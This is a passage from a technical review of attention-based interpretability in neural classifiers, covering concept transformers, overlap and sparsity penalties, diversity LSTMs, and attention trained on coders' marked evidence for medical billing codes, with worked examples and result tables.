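where β꜀ᵢ, computed from the concept's value vector, is the effect of concept c on class i. These effects are the same for every image, so only the relevances can change from one image to the next.

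Suppose the model gives "black wing" a relevance of 0.6 and "red body" 0.4. "Black wing" has an effect of 4 for the scarlet tanager and 0 for the summer tanager, and "red body" has effects of 2 and 3. The logits are 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2 for the scarlet tanager and 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for the summer tanager, which gives the scarlet tanager a probability of 0.88. Setting the relevance of "black wing" to zero changes the logits to 0.8 and 1.2 and lowers the probability to 0.40.

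Their Proposition 1 generalises this. Let a concept's preferred class be the one on which it has the largest effect. Setting the concept's relevance to zero always lowers the probability of that class, because the class's logit falls relative to every other class's, and the softmax therefore gives it a smaller share.

The proposition also states that a concept's relevance and the probability of its preferred class are positively correlated. The proof establishes this only when the other relevances stay fixed, which they can't in real images because the relevances sum to one. Suppose two concepts both favour the scarlet tanager, with effects of 4 and 6, and have no effect on its rival. If their relevances change from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.4 and 0.6, the scarlet tanager's logit rises from 4.8 to 5.2. The scarlet tanager becomes more probable even though the first concept's relevance has fallen.

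Rigotti and colleagues ran two experiments on the trained model. In the first, they rebuilt bird images patch by patch, starting with the patches that gave the most weight to any one concept. The chance of recognising the bird reached half its maximum after 34 patches, compared with 60 in random order. This is evidence that the weights are related to the decision, but random order is an easy baseline to beat, since any method that shows the bird before the background should do better. In the second experiment, they recoloured a red cardinal blue. Attention moved from "red forehead" to "blue forehead", and the prediction changed to indigo bunting. This result links the named concept to the prediction more closely, but it comes from a single image.

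### What the values and the encoder can hide

A map of the attention weights does not show the effects β. In the tanager example, "red body" favours the summer tanager, but on the map it looks like evidence for the scarlet tanager because it has 40 per cent of the relevance. Setting its relevance to zero would raise the scarlet tanager's probability from 0.88 to 0.92. Because the effects are fixed after training, a developer could publish them next to the map, which would solve this problem for a model with one head.

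The experiments use several heads, each with its own values. The published code averages the weights over the heads before returning them for display. A concept with a weight of 0.8 in the first head and 0 in the second therefore looks the same as one with 0 in the first and 0.8 in the second, though the two may affect the classes quite differently.

The encoder, the network that turns the image into patch vectors, poses a harder problem. Proposition 1 covers only what happens after the model has computed the weights, so it holds whether or not the "black wing" column responds to black wings. Its proof never uses the concept labels and therefore also applies at λ = 0, when the columns have no names. Supervision ties each column to a named concept, but only as well as the model fits the labels. The encoder could still give "black wing" a weight of 0.52 for one species and 0.48 for another,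 passing on the species' identity through a difference that no reader would notice.

Researchers call this leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) describe it as the use of unintended information within the learned concepts, and introduce two ways to measure it. One compares how much a predicted concept reveals about the class with how much the concept's true value reveals. The other makes the same comparison for how much one concept reveals about another. According to *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), extra information about the class can be useful if the list of concepts is incomplete, but leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

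*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four related models, though not to the Concept Transformer. A concept bottleneck model, which predicts the concepts and then predicts the class from them, scored 0.052 for leakage about the class. A variant with a richer vector for each concept scored 0.098. Another model scored almost zero, but only because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so low leakage doesn't show that a model's prediction depends on its concepts.

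Hong and colleagues found a simpler failure in the Concept Transformer. They used the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 as concepts and had the model predict the family each image belongs to. The model chose the right family for 92.1 per cent of images, but its most heavily weighted concept was right for only 73.3 per cent. In at least 18.8 per cent of cases, it therefore chose the right family while giving the most weight to a wrong concept. For example, it classified a picture of a boy as "people" with most weight on "baby". Hong and colleagues suggest that the model hallucinates concepts to get the family right. The explanation could still be faithful to the model despite being wrong about the picture, since weight on "baby" does raise the logit for "people".

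### Successors

Hong and colleagues replaced the fixed concept vectors with vectors that the model computes from each image. On CUB, their best version reached 91.2 per cent with concept labels and 90.9 without. On 200 classes of ImageNet without concept labels, their model scored 83.7 per cent, against 27.0 for the Concept Transformer and 83.3 for an ordinary vision transformer.

They say that Proposition 1 still guarantees faithfulness, but the guarantee is weaker because the effects β now depend on the image. "Black wing" can favour a tanager in one picture and a crow in the next. Two images with identical attention maps can get different predictions because the value vectors also contain information about the image. This extra source of information may be one reason the model hardly needs concept labels to classify well.

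Sinha and colleagues kept the loss on the attention weights and added image features at several scales. With a large vision transformer on CUB, the share of annotated concept pixels that the attention identified rose from 83.6 to 87.2 per cent, and accuracy from 86.3 to 87.3 per cent. They also corrected concepts by hand in misclassified images and counted how many predictions this fixed. Their own model did best on this test, and their version of the Concept Transformer did worse than an ordinary concept bottleneck model. A linear formula from concepts to classes evidently does not ensure that correcting a concept will correct the prediction.

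Other recent models supervise the concepts without setting a target for the attention weights. *ViConEx-Med* (2025), a model for medical images, has a separate learned input for each concept and trains the concept scores on labels for the whole image. *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives each concept its own attention and trains the concepts related to an image's class to score higher than the others. Labelling whole images takes less work than labelling regions, but whole-image labels don't specify where the model should attend for each concept, just as CAML's document labels don't specify where it should attend for each diagnosis code.

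## Penalties that keep the attention of different classes apart

Training a network to attend to particular words, frames or regions requires someone to label them first. Without such labels, a designer can still assume that different classes have different evidence, and penalise overlap between the attention maps for different classes.

### What the overlap penalty rewards

Lin and colleagues penalise ‖AAᵀ − I‖², where each row of A contains one head's attention weights. For example, if two heads both put all their weight on "cheap" in the three-word review "cheap but noisy", both rows are (1, 0, 0) and all four entries of AAᵀ are 1. Subtracting I leaves a 1 in each of the two off-diagonal positions, so the penalty is 1² + 1² = 2. If the second head moves all its weight to "noisy", AAᵀ equals I and the penalty is 0.

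| First head | Second head | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "cheap" | "cheap" | 2 |
| "cheap" | "noisy" | 0 |
| Half "cheap", half "but" | "noisy" | 0.25 |
| Half "cheap", half "but" | Half "but", half "noisy" | 0.625 |

In the third row the heads have no word in common, but the penalty is above zero because the first head uses two words. In the last row both heads use "but". That overlap adds only 0.125 to the penalty, and the other 0.5 comes from each head spreading its weight over two words. Lin and colleagues intended the penalty to discourage this spreading. They had tried pushing the maps apart with a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, but training was unstable, and that measure doesn't favor heads that put their weight on few words.

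Lin and colleagues used 30 heads, none assigned to a class. With the penalty, accuracy rose from 61.74 to 64.21 per cent at predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews, and from 79.27 to 80.45 per cent at predicting the age group of Twitter users. There was no clear difference on sentence pairs. Without the penalty, the attention model did slightly worse on Yelp than a similar network with max-pooling (61.99 per cent), so its whole advantage there depended on the penalty. But the Yelp test set has only 2,000 reviews, and they trained one model per setting, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

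The penalty also changed where the heads attended. In one tweet, many heads put their weight on "it" without the penalty, and the combined attention moved to "mail-replies spam" when the penalty was added. *Repulsive Attention* (2020) shows a similar collapse, in which almost all of a model's heads attend to the same word, "amazing".

*Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling* (2018) proposes separate penalties for heads with similar parameters, similar attention weights or similar outputs, and each penalty stops once the heads differ by a set amount. Pîslar and Rei's penalty on similar queries is of the first kind. The three kinds are not equivalent, because two heads with different queries can still produce the same attention weights, and different weights can produce nearly the same output if the words' vectors are alike.

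### Separate maps for food and service

In *CAN*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2018) applied the penalty to maps that do belong to known categories. Their model takes a sentence from a restaurant review and predicts a separate sentiment for each aspect the sentence mentions, such as food or service. Each aspect has its own learned query and so its own attention map. With ordinary training, an aspect's map often gave high weights to words about a different aspect. In one sentence, the maps for food and service both gave high weights to "outstanding", which described only the food.

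They tested two penalties:

sparsity: |Σₗ αₗ² − 1|, for the weights αₗ of one aspect

orthogonality: ‖MMᵀ − I‖, for the matrix M of all the aspects' weights

The second includes the first, because the diagonal of MMᵀ contains the sums of squares. (The published formula has MᵀM, which would compare words instead of aspects.)

Neither penalty needs labelled positions, but the orthogonality penalty did need some annotation. Hu and colleagues read every sentence that had several aspects and marked whether the aspects shared any evidence. About 85 per cent of these sentences had no overlap, and they applied the penalty only to those.

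The table shows accuracy at choosing between positive, neutral and negative sentiment on two collections of reviews. The last two rows add a second task, detecting which aspects a sentence mentions, and the penalties apply to both tasks.

| Network | Reviews | No penalty | Sparsity | Orthogonality (includes sparsity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2014 | 81.24 | 82.28 | 82.81 |
| Basic | 2015 | 73.37 | 75.62 | 76.92 |
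| Aspect vector added to each word | 2014 | 82.18 | 81.97 | 83.33 |
| Aspect vector added to each word | 2015 | 74.56 | 77.28 | 78.58 |
| Two tasks | 2014 | 82.60 | 83.23 | 84.28 |
| Two tasks | 2015 | 76.33 | 78.22 | 77.51 |

The orthogonality penalty gave better results than no penalty in every row, by up to 4 points. But in four of the six rows, sparsity alone produced more than 60 per cent of that gain, and in the last row the orthogonality penalty did worse than sparsity alone. The small extra effect of keeping aspects apart is not surprising, since only 415 of the 2,535 training sentences in the 2014 collection have several aspects that do not overlap.

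An aspect's attention weights must sum to one even when the sentence doesn't mention that aspect. Hu and colleagues found that in such cases the weights often fell on words such as "the" and "was". Forcing the maps for all the unmentioned aspects apart would be pointless, so the second task averages them into a single map before applying the penalty. The average can stay on the filler words, while the penalty keeps the maps for mentioned aspects away from those words. This raised F1 for detecting aspects from 0.859 to 0.877 on the 2014 reviews, and from 0.556 to 0.578 on the 2015 ones.

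The only evidence about the maps themselves is pictures in which the two aspects' weights barely overlap after training. Hu and colleagues did not test whether the maps are faithful. The maps may not be, because the sentiment prediction combines the attention-weighted summary with the network's final vector for the whole sentence, so information can reach the prediction without passing through the map.

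Medical images often show several diseases at once, so distinct maps are attractive there too. In *Multi-Label Attention mAP Assisted Deep Feature Learning for Medical Image Classification*, Mahapatra and Reyes (2022) added a loss that encourages a more distinctive map for each class, without changing the network's architecture. They report better classification than with other attention methods, and more plausible maps, meaning maps that agreed more closely with clinical experts. However, *Information Bottleneck-based Causal Attention for Multi-label Medical Image Recognition* (2025) argues that class-specific attention still picks up features irrelevant to the class, and tries to separate the real causes from spurious ones and noise.

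### When classes share evidence

In "cheap but noisy", the word "but" matters to both the positive and the negative class because it marks the contrast between them. A model with a head for each class would be penalized if both heads attended to it. Hu and colleagues give a stronger example, "I was highly disappointed by their service and food", where "highly disappointed" is the evidence for both service and food. Their model handled this sentence correctly, but they had marked it as overlapping, so only the sparsity penalty applied to it.

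Marking overlaps by hand is feasible for five aspects of a restaurant but would be much harder for thousands of diagnosis codes. Many of these codes are variants of one disease, and the same sentence in a patient's record can support several of them. Mrini and colleagues did not penalize overlapping attention in their parser because they expected related categories to overlap.

Rewarding concentrated attention can also take weight away from necessary words. Hu and colleagues discuss an error on "dinner here is never disappointing", where the attention map for food picked out "disappointing" but missed "never". They suspect the cause was a poor representation of the sentence or the aspect. But the penalty also favors this error, since it is 0.5 when the weight is split evenly between the two words and zero when all the weight is on "disappointing".

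The model can also keep using a word after a head drops it from its attention map. The vector at "noisy" also reflects the "but" before it, so moving weight from "but" to "noisy" may change the map more than it changes the evidence the model uses. In that case, the penalty would make the map tidier but less faithful.

### Making the words' vectors more distinct

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) addresses this mixing directly. It uses LSTMs, recurrent networks that compute a vector called a hidden state for each word in its context, with a single attention map over these states. Its penalty separates the hidden states of different words rather than the attention maps of different heads.

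Suppose two words have the hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1). Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the summary (10, 0.8), and swapping the weights gives (10, −0.8), nearly the same vector. If the states were (10, 0) and (0, 10), the swap would change the summary from (9, 1) to (1, 9). Mohankumar and colleagues measure the similarity of hidden states by conicity, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all of them. Conicity is 0.995 for the first pair and 0.71 for the second. In ordinary LSTMs it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, far above the values for random directions.

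A classifier could rely entirely on the small second number in the first pair, so high conicity doesn't prove that the attention weights are irrelevant. Mohankumar and colleagues therefore also shuffled the attention weights of trained models. On several datasets, the ordinary LSTM's output hardly changed. They then trained a "diversity" LSTM by adding conicity, multiplied by a constant, to the loss. Shuffling its attention weights changed the output much more, and its decisions changed after fewer of the hidden states with the highest weights were removed.

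These two tests concern hidden states, which may still contain information from other words. Two further tests examine the words more directly. One correlates the attention weights with gradients for each word. The other measures how much attention falls on a short extract, picked by a second network, that is nearly enough for the classifier. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the ordinary LSTM first, then the diversity LSTM.

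| Texts | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with gradients | Attention on the extract | Extract's share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST) | 81.79, 79.95 | 0.71, 0.83 | 0.348, 0.624 | 0.240, 0.175 |
| Yelp reviews | 95.60, 95.40 | 0.55, 0.79 | 0.438, 0.574 | 0.173, 0.160 |
| Amazon reviews | 93.73, 92.90 | 0.43, 0.77 | 0.346, 0.396 | 0.162, 0.240 |
| Tweets on drug reactions | 87.02, 87.04 | 0.65, 0.80 | 0.284, 0.764 | 0.225, 0.306 |

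The correlation with gradients rose on 13 of 14 tasks, all except sentence pairs. The extracts are weaker evidence on Amazon reviews, where they grew by about half but their share of the attention grew by only a seventh. Accuracy usually changed little, though it fell from 63.07 to 58.19 per cent on questions about CNN news articles.

Plausibility improved as well. On Yelp, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6 to 3.1 per cent. Annotators compared the two models' attention maps for 200 examples from each of four datasets and preferred the diversity LSTM's maps in 62 to 99 per cent of cases. Unusually, plausibility and several signs of faithfulness improved together. This may be because the penalty acts on the vectors that attention combines, while an overlap penalty acts only on the weights.

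Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, propose the related remedy of penalising the distance between a word's hidden state and its input vector, or training the network to predict masked words as well as the class. They conclude that this makes attention more credible as a faithful explanation. However, they define faithful attention partly by whether it falls on words a human reader would consider relevant, which is plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms.

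### Does sparse attention explain more?

The overlap penalty makes attention sparser as well as more distinct, and sparsity alone has been tested more. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) replaced the softmax with functions that can give a word a weight of exactly zero. One of these, sparsemax, subtracts a threshold from every attention score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to one. For the scores 0, 1 and 2, the threshold is 1 and the weights are 0, 0 and 1, whereas a softmax gives all three words some weight.

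They trained recurrent networks and small transformers on three two-class tasks and compared the attention weights with gradients for both the words and the hidden states. The table shows rank correlations, with softmax first and sparsemax second.

| Importance of | Network | IMDb film reviews | Newsgroup posts | SST film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Recurrent | 0.36, 0.31 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.45 |
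| Words | Transformer | 0.67, 0.44 | 0.54, 0.47 | 0.72, 0.67 |
| Hidden states | Recurrent | 0.77, 0.98 | 0.78, 0.98 | 0.80, 0.97 |
| Hidden states | Transformer | 0.76, 0.92 | 0.62, 0.76 | 0.89, 0.88 |

Sparsemax brought attention closer to the importance of hidden states, but not consistently closer to the importance of words. The results were similarly mixed when importance was measured by removing one word at a time instead of by gradients. Across both methods, the correlation for words rose in five comparisons and fell in seven. The near-perfect figures for hidden states in the recurrent networks are less impressive than they look, because a state with zero weight contributes nothing to the summary and so normally has a zero gradient too.

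Meister and colleagues conclude that sparsity may make attention an even less plausible guide to a model's behaviour, but their results support only the weaker conclusion that sparsity does not reliably help. They emphasise that attention matched the words steadily less well as sparsity increased, a pattern that comes from IMDb alone. They also say that sparser attention spread importance over more words, but the negative correlations they report for this (−0.41 to −0.94) would mean the opposite, so either the signs or the interpretation must be wrong.

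*The Explanation Game* (2020) is more favourable. It treats an explanation as a message to a layperson (a human or another model) about a classifier's decision, and finds that sparse attention communicates decisions effectively. But a word such as "awful" would help anyone guess a negative decision, even if the classifier had not relied on it.

### A test with known evidence

Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, 2022) avoided this problem by building a task in which they knew the evidence. Each input is a mosaic of nine small photographs. One shows a car, a plane or a bird and determines the label, and the other eight are background from other classes. A network computes an attention weight for each photograph, and a second network classifies the weighted average. They counted how often the photograph that determines the label got the highest weight.

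The experiments included averaging the raw photographs and averaging features from a hidden layer. They also included an entropy penalty, which favours concentrated weights, and the spherical softmax, which squares each score and divides it by the sum of the squares. All figures are percentages.

| Attention | Accuracy, raw photographs | Right photograph on top | Accuracy, hidden features | Right photograph on top |
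|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0 | 79.8 | 95.1 | 86.2 |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.8 | 80.0 | 95.4 | 83.6 |
| Sparsemax | 95.8 | 91.4 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2 | 91.1 | 95.1 | 91.3 |

When the model averaged raw photographs using softmax weights, it labelled at least 15 per cent of the mosaics correctly while giving the highest weight to a background photograph. Sparsemax greatly reduced such errors for raw photographs, but not for hidden features, which are what most attention layers average. The spherical softmax did best on hidden features, although its weights there were slightly less concentrated than the ordinary softmax's, so sparsity itself doesn't explain the improvement.

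A simpler version of the task, with points on a plane instead of photographs, shows how a model can be accurate even when its attention map is wrong. The attention network gave the highest weight to the right point for two of the three classes, but tended to give it to the background for the third. The classifier learned to recognise the resulting blend, so it reached 100 per cent accuracy even though the right point had the highest weight only about 67 per cent of the time. A classifier with one map per class could likewise recognise a class by the lack of evidence for the others, and keeping the maps apart would not prevent this.

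More recent work makes attention sparse throughout a language model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues training an existing model with a sparsity penalty while holding its original loss constant. Each task then relies on fewer heads and fewer connections between words. Sparsity in every layer might also reduce the mixing that was a problem in the earlier models, since each word's vector would draw on fewer others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes this kind of training as making attention patterns interpretable, but notes that it requires additional training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention*, however, warns that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour".

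## Training each class's attention on its own evidence in medical coding

A penalty that pushes two classes' attention maps apart contains no information about where the evidence for either class is. In medical coding, professionals have marked the evidence for each code. A hospital record often gets more than ten billing codes for diagnoses and procedures, and models such as CAML give every code its own attention map. Researchers can train the map for "congestive heart failure" on the words that justify that code, and the map for "acute kidney failure" on different words in the same record. They can then check both maps against marked evidence in new records.

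### What the professional coders marked

*MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023) is the first public collection of such evidence. Its records come from MIMIC-III, the intensive-care database that also supplied CAML's training data. Two professional coders coded the records as hospital stays (inpatient coding), and two others coded them for doctors' fees (professional-fee coding), which follows different rules.

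| | Inpatient | Professional fee |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 302 | 52 |
| Evidence spans | 3,934 | 5,563 |
| Evidence to mark for each code | Sufficient | Complete |
| Agreement before review | 0.53 | 0.24 |
| Agreement after review | 0.97 | 0.96 |

A chart contains all the notes from one stay, and an evidence span is a stretch of text that supports a particular code. Spans average about two tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The inpatient coders could move on once they had enough evidence to justify a code, and they averaged 13 spans per chart. The professional-fee coders tried to mark all the evidence, so they averaged 107.

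The agreement figures are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. They come from three charts that both members of a team marked independently. The coders then discussed their differences, and a supervisor settled any that remained. The figures after review therefore show that the coders could reach a consensus, but they don't show whether the coders would mark a new chart the same way.

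Many disagreements between coders were harmless. For example, one coder marked "asystole" in one note and another marked "cardiac arrest" in a different note, and both are correct evidence for the same code. But a model still loses points when it highlights a valid passage that the coder skipped, so Cheng and colleagues also report a position-independent score, which accepts the right words wherever they occur in the record.

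The complete evidence does not reliably include the sufficient evidence. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) compared notes that both teams had coded and found 331 codes in common. The inpatient evidence was a strict subset of the professional-fee evidence for only 55 of these codes. This may understate the overlap, because identical markings would not count as a strict subset.

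No model can be expected to match such evidence perfectly, because annotators themselves disagree. For *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, which uses a newer set of hospital records, a second annotator re-marked the evidence for some of the codes in 13 summaries. Agreement between the two annotators, measured by F1, was 53.3 per cent for tokens and 31.6 per cent for whole spans.

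### A loss on each code's attention

Cheng and colleagues started from EffectiveCAN, a convolutional network with one attention map per code, and trained it with the loss

L = L_codes + λ KL(t, a)

L_codes is the ordinary loss on the codes, a contains a code's attention weights and t is the target from the marked evidence. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If t divides a weight of one equally among n marked words, then

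KL(t, a) = −ln n − (1/n) Σ ln aⱼ (over the marked words)

The unmarked words do not appear in this formula, but any weight on them leaves less for the marked ones. Suppose the evidence is "congestive heart failure" and the three words have weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. The loss is 0.56. If each word has a weight of 0.3 instead, the loss falls to 0.11, although the total weight on the phrase is still 0.9.

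The loss also penalises some good attention. Suppose a record mentions "hypertension" twice and the coder marked only the first mention. A head that splits its weight equally between the two has a loss of 0.69, while a head that puts all its weight on the first has a loss of zero. This is a drawback of training on sufficient evidence, as Cheng and colleagues did in their main experiment.

They trained on 47,719 discharge summaries with codes only and 181 with marked evidence, less than 0.4 per cent of the total. They used another 60 summaries for validation and 61 for testing. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, and the evidence scores are averages over three training runs.

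| Score | Codes only | With the attention loss |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence tokens, in the marked place | 36.2 | 43.0 |
| Evidence tokens, anywhere | 47.7 | 56.8 |
| Whole evidence spans, in the marked place | 25.3 | 27.8 |
| Whole evidence spans, anywhere | 34.9 | 39.2 |
| Codes | 58.4 | 58.5 |

The coding score was unchanged partly because Cheng and colleagues chose λ to keep it close to the baseline. The supervised heads' gain in plausibility came almost entirely from recall, which rose from 33.2 to 46.3 per cent for tokens in the marked place, while precision hardly changed (40.1 to 40.5 per cent).

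Their examples show the same pattern. For heart failure, the original model highlighted "Congestive", while the supervised one highlighted "Congestive heart failure". For acute kidney failure, the original highlighted "renal" and "creatinine", a substance measured in blood tests to check the kidneys, while the supervised model highlighted "Acute Renal Failure" and "renal failure". The supervised model still had difficulty with longer phrases. In a sample of 50 pieces of evidence, it exactly matched 30 of the 33 single-token ones but only 3 of the 17 longer ones.

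Cheng and colleagues also varied the number of marked summaries, using a smaller λ. On the validation data, the F1 for evidence tokens was 32.0 with no marked summaries, 33.2 with 121, 36.2 with 181 and 36.8 with 242. Most of the improvement came between 121 and 181 summaries, so a much smaller annotation project might have shown almost no benefit.

Cheng and colleagues also used the evidence labels to train separate layers, instead of supervising the attention weights directly. These layers tag each token as evidence or not, using the attention weights as one of their inputs. The best of these taggers reached an F1 of 41.9, slightly below supervised attention's 43.0. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the taggers needed more data.

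### Better explanations without training on evidence

Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, asked whether the marked evidence was necessary. They used a transformer that had already learned from medical text, again with one attention map per code. One version trained its attention on the marked evidence with the same kind of divergence loss. Another used no evidence and instead penalised the input gradients:

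L = L_codes + λ‖∇L_codes‖

Here ∇L_codes measures how much the loss on the codes would change if the input tokens' vectors changed slightly, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose the loss has a gradient of 3 for "hypertension" and 0.2 for each of 100 filler words. The penalty is √(9 + 100 × 0.04), or about 3.6. If the model stopped depending on the filler words, the penalty would fall to 3. It should therefore discourage the model from relying slightly on many irrelevant words, although it also discourages strong reliance on relevant ones.

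In another version, a trained model learned to make the same predictions with about 90 per cent of the tokens masked, which should also teach it to ignore irrelevant words.

Edin and colleagues also changed how they scored the words after training. Their method, AttInGrad, gives token n the score

aₙ × ‖xₙ ⊙ ∂f/∂xₙ‖

where aₙ is the attention weight, xₙ is the token's input vector, f is the model's output for the code and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The second factor estimates how sensitive the output is to the token itself. If a comma has an attention weight of 0.4 and a sensitivity of 0.1, its score is 0.04. "Hypertension", with 0.3 and 0.8, gets 0.24 and ranks above the comma despite having less attention.

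Attention often ranked tokens without letters or digits, such as commas, among the most important. These tokens made up 32.2 per cent of the test records but only 5.8 per cent of the marked evidence. Edin and colleagues suspect that the earlier layers store information about the surrounding text at these positions. Ordinary training doesn't determine which positions hold that information, so they could differ between runs. This would explain why attention's agreement with the coders varied so much from run to run.

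The table shows averages over ten training runs. The last three columns give the F1 for evidence tokens when the word scores come from attention, the sensitivity factor alone (gradients) or AttInGrad.

| Training | Coding F1 | Attention | Gradients | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes only | 67.7 | 36.6 | 31.6 | 41.5 |
| Marked evidence | 67.5 | 42.2 | 32.0 | 43.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 68.0 | 37.7 | 33.0 | 41.2 |
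| Token masking | 68.1 | 37.0 | 33.1 | 41.9 |

AttInGrad nearly matches supervised attention without training on any evidence. The gradient penalty contributes little to this result, since AttInGrad did about as well without it. On a larger test set of 242 records, the penalty raised AttInGrad from 41.5 to 42.2 and attention from 36.4 to 38.5, but these gains are small compared with the variation between runs.

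In an even simpler fix, Edin and colleagues took the model trained only on codes and zeroed its attention on every token without letters or digits. This raised the F1 for attention from 36.5 to 40.2, about two thirds of the gain from training on marked evidence. Much of what the attention heads learned from the marked evidence may therefore have been to avoid punctuation.

### Which words the supervised model relied on

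Supervision barely improved how well the model's gradients matched the words that coders marked (31.6 to 32.0), and two other gradient-based methods improved just as little. If the model had learned to rely on those words, its gradients should have matched them better too. Edin and colleagues therefore suspect that the attention loss mainly corrects attention as an explanation, without changing the model's underlying logic. Their results fit this well, though a loss applied to so few records might be too weak to change what the model relies on.

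Supervision raised the attention heads' agreement with the coders even for codes the model failed to predict, from 27.7 to 33.5. The gain was about the same for codes it predicted correctly, from 39.6 to 45.2. Coding accuracy did not improve, so a head can evidently learn to highlight the right words without the model becoming more likely to assign the code.

Edin and colleagues also measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two proxies for faithfulness. They hid up to 100 of the highest-scoring tokens to measure comprehensiveness and kept only those tokens to measure sufficiency. In both cases they averaged the fall in the model's output as a share of its original value. Each cell gives comprehensiveness first (higher is better), then sufficiency (lower is better).

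| Training | Attention | Gradients | AttInGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes only | 0.82, 0.29 | 0.75, 0.17 | 0.86, 0.22 |
| Marked evidence | 0.84, 0.42 | 0.76, 0.26 | 0.86, 0.34 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85, 0.23 | 0.77, 0.14 | 0.87, 0.17 |
| Token masking | 0.82, 0.24 | 0.76, 0.15 | 0.86, 0.18 |

Supervised attention looks less faithful by sufficiency, where lower is better. Edin and colleagues stress that its score is twice that of their best unsupervised combination, AttInGrad with token masking. But sufficiency also got worse for the supervised model's gradients, probably because this model reacts more strongly when most of a record is missing, whichever method picks the remaining words. Token masking trains a model on records with most tokens hidden, so it has an advantage on this test.

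Comparing methods within each model avoids this problem. Attention's sufficiency score was 1.7 times that of gradients in the model trained only on codes and 1.6 times in the model supervised with marked evidence. Its lead over gradients in comprehensiveness was also similar in the two models, at 0.07 and 0.08. So training on marked evidence clearly made attention more plausible, but did not clearly make it more or less faithful.

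### Exact matches and the cut-off

Beckh and colleagues examined what these differences would mean for someone using the highlights. They used two trained models released by Edin and colleagues, the supervised model and the unsupervised model with the best explanations. The unsupervised one used the gradient penalty. They explained both with AttInGrad and compared the highlights with 586 marked pieces of evidence.

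The supervised model produced more exact matches, fewer empty explanations and fewer that missed the evidence completely. It found at least one correct token in roughly 80 per cent of cases. However, the two models' explanations fell into the same match category 74 per cent of the time, and the models coded almost equally well, predicting 374 and 379 of the 586 codes. Beckh and colleagues recommend paying for marked evidence when a system needs exact matches, but say it may not be worth the cost otherwise.

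Some of the apparent misses were correct words in another part of the record. Two of the researchers read the misses and judged that 46 per cent of the supervised model's highlights and 53 per cent of the unsupervised model's had the same meaning as the marked evidence. The supervised model's advantage in avoiding misses is therefore probably smaller than it appears from the raw counts.

Beckh and colleagues also point out that the unsupervised approach still used some annotation. AttInGrad gives every token a score, so someone must choose a cut-off for highlighting. Edin and colleagues chose the one that gave the best F1 on the 60 marked validation records. This does not undermine their result about ranking, because the area under the precision-recall curve needs no cut-off. It was 37.8 for AttInGrad with token masking and 37.3 for supervised attention. But a hospital without marked evidence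 would need another way to choose the cut-off.

A more difficult problem remained after both kinds of training. Beckh and colleagues found drugs highlighted alongside diagnoses, such as "acyclovir" with "shingles", and related conditions highlighted as evidence, such as "anxiety" for a depressive disorder. A drug doesn't establish a diagnosis, since doctors can prescribe it for other reasons. Training the attention to leave the drug out would make the highlight more plausible, but less faithful if the model still used the drug.

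The plausibility scores also leave out codes that the model predicts by mistake, because the coders marked no evidence for them. A convincing highlight could do the most harm in these cases.

### Evidence from language models

Large language models are a cheaper source of evidence labels. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* used Gemini 2 Flash to mark evidence in about 83,000 discharge summaries, then trained a coding model's attention on those labels. The F1 for evidence tokens rose only from 9.5 to 10.6, and the coding F1 went from 73.4 to 73.3.

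These evidence scores are low partly because the researchers highlighted 50 tokens for every code. Their human annotators had marked about 13 per code on average, so even a perfect ranking would give an F1 of only about 42. In the same study, a separate tagger trained to find and label evidence had an F1 of 26.5 for whole spans, compared with 4.1 for an ordinary coding model's attention. But the tagger was worse at assigning codes, with a macro-F1 of 53.5 compared with the coding model's 61.1.

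A language model can also write out the evidence. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *From Documents to Spans*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to copy a phrase from the record and then give the code it supports. The model first learned to match 200,000 short phrases with codes. It then learned to find such phrases in 248 full documents, while still training on the short phrases. The table shows how each part of the training affected coding on MDACE.

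| Training data | Coding F1 |
|---|---|
| Full documents, codes only | 36.8 |
| Full documents, evidence written before each code | 43.9 |
| Added phrases from other records | 48.9 |
| Added synthetic phrases for rare codes | 53.7 |
| Replaced unsuitable phrases | 57.2 |

PLM-ICD, a transformer with an attention map per code, scored 54.8 on the same test after training on about 120,000 documents. On a separate set of outpatient notes, the gap was 67.3 to 21.0. (The MDACE scores are lower than those of Edin and colleagues partly because this test covers about 70,000 possible codes from a newer version of the coding system.)

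Training a language model to write evidence raised the coding score by 7.1 points, whereas training attention on evidence had no effect on the score. The two experiments use different models, but a plausible reason for the contrast is that a language model uses its earlier output as input, so a phrase it has written, such as "right wrist sprain", becomes part of the input for predicting the code. Adding a loss to an attention map gives the coding model no new input.

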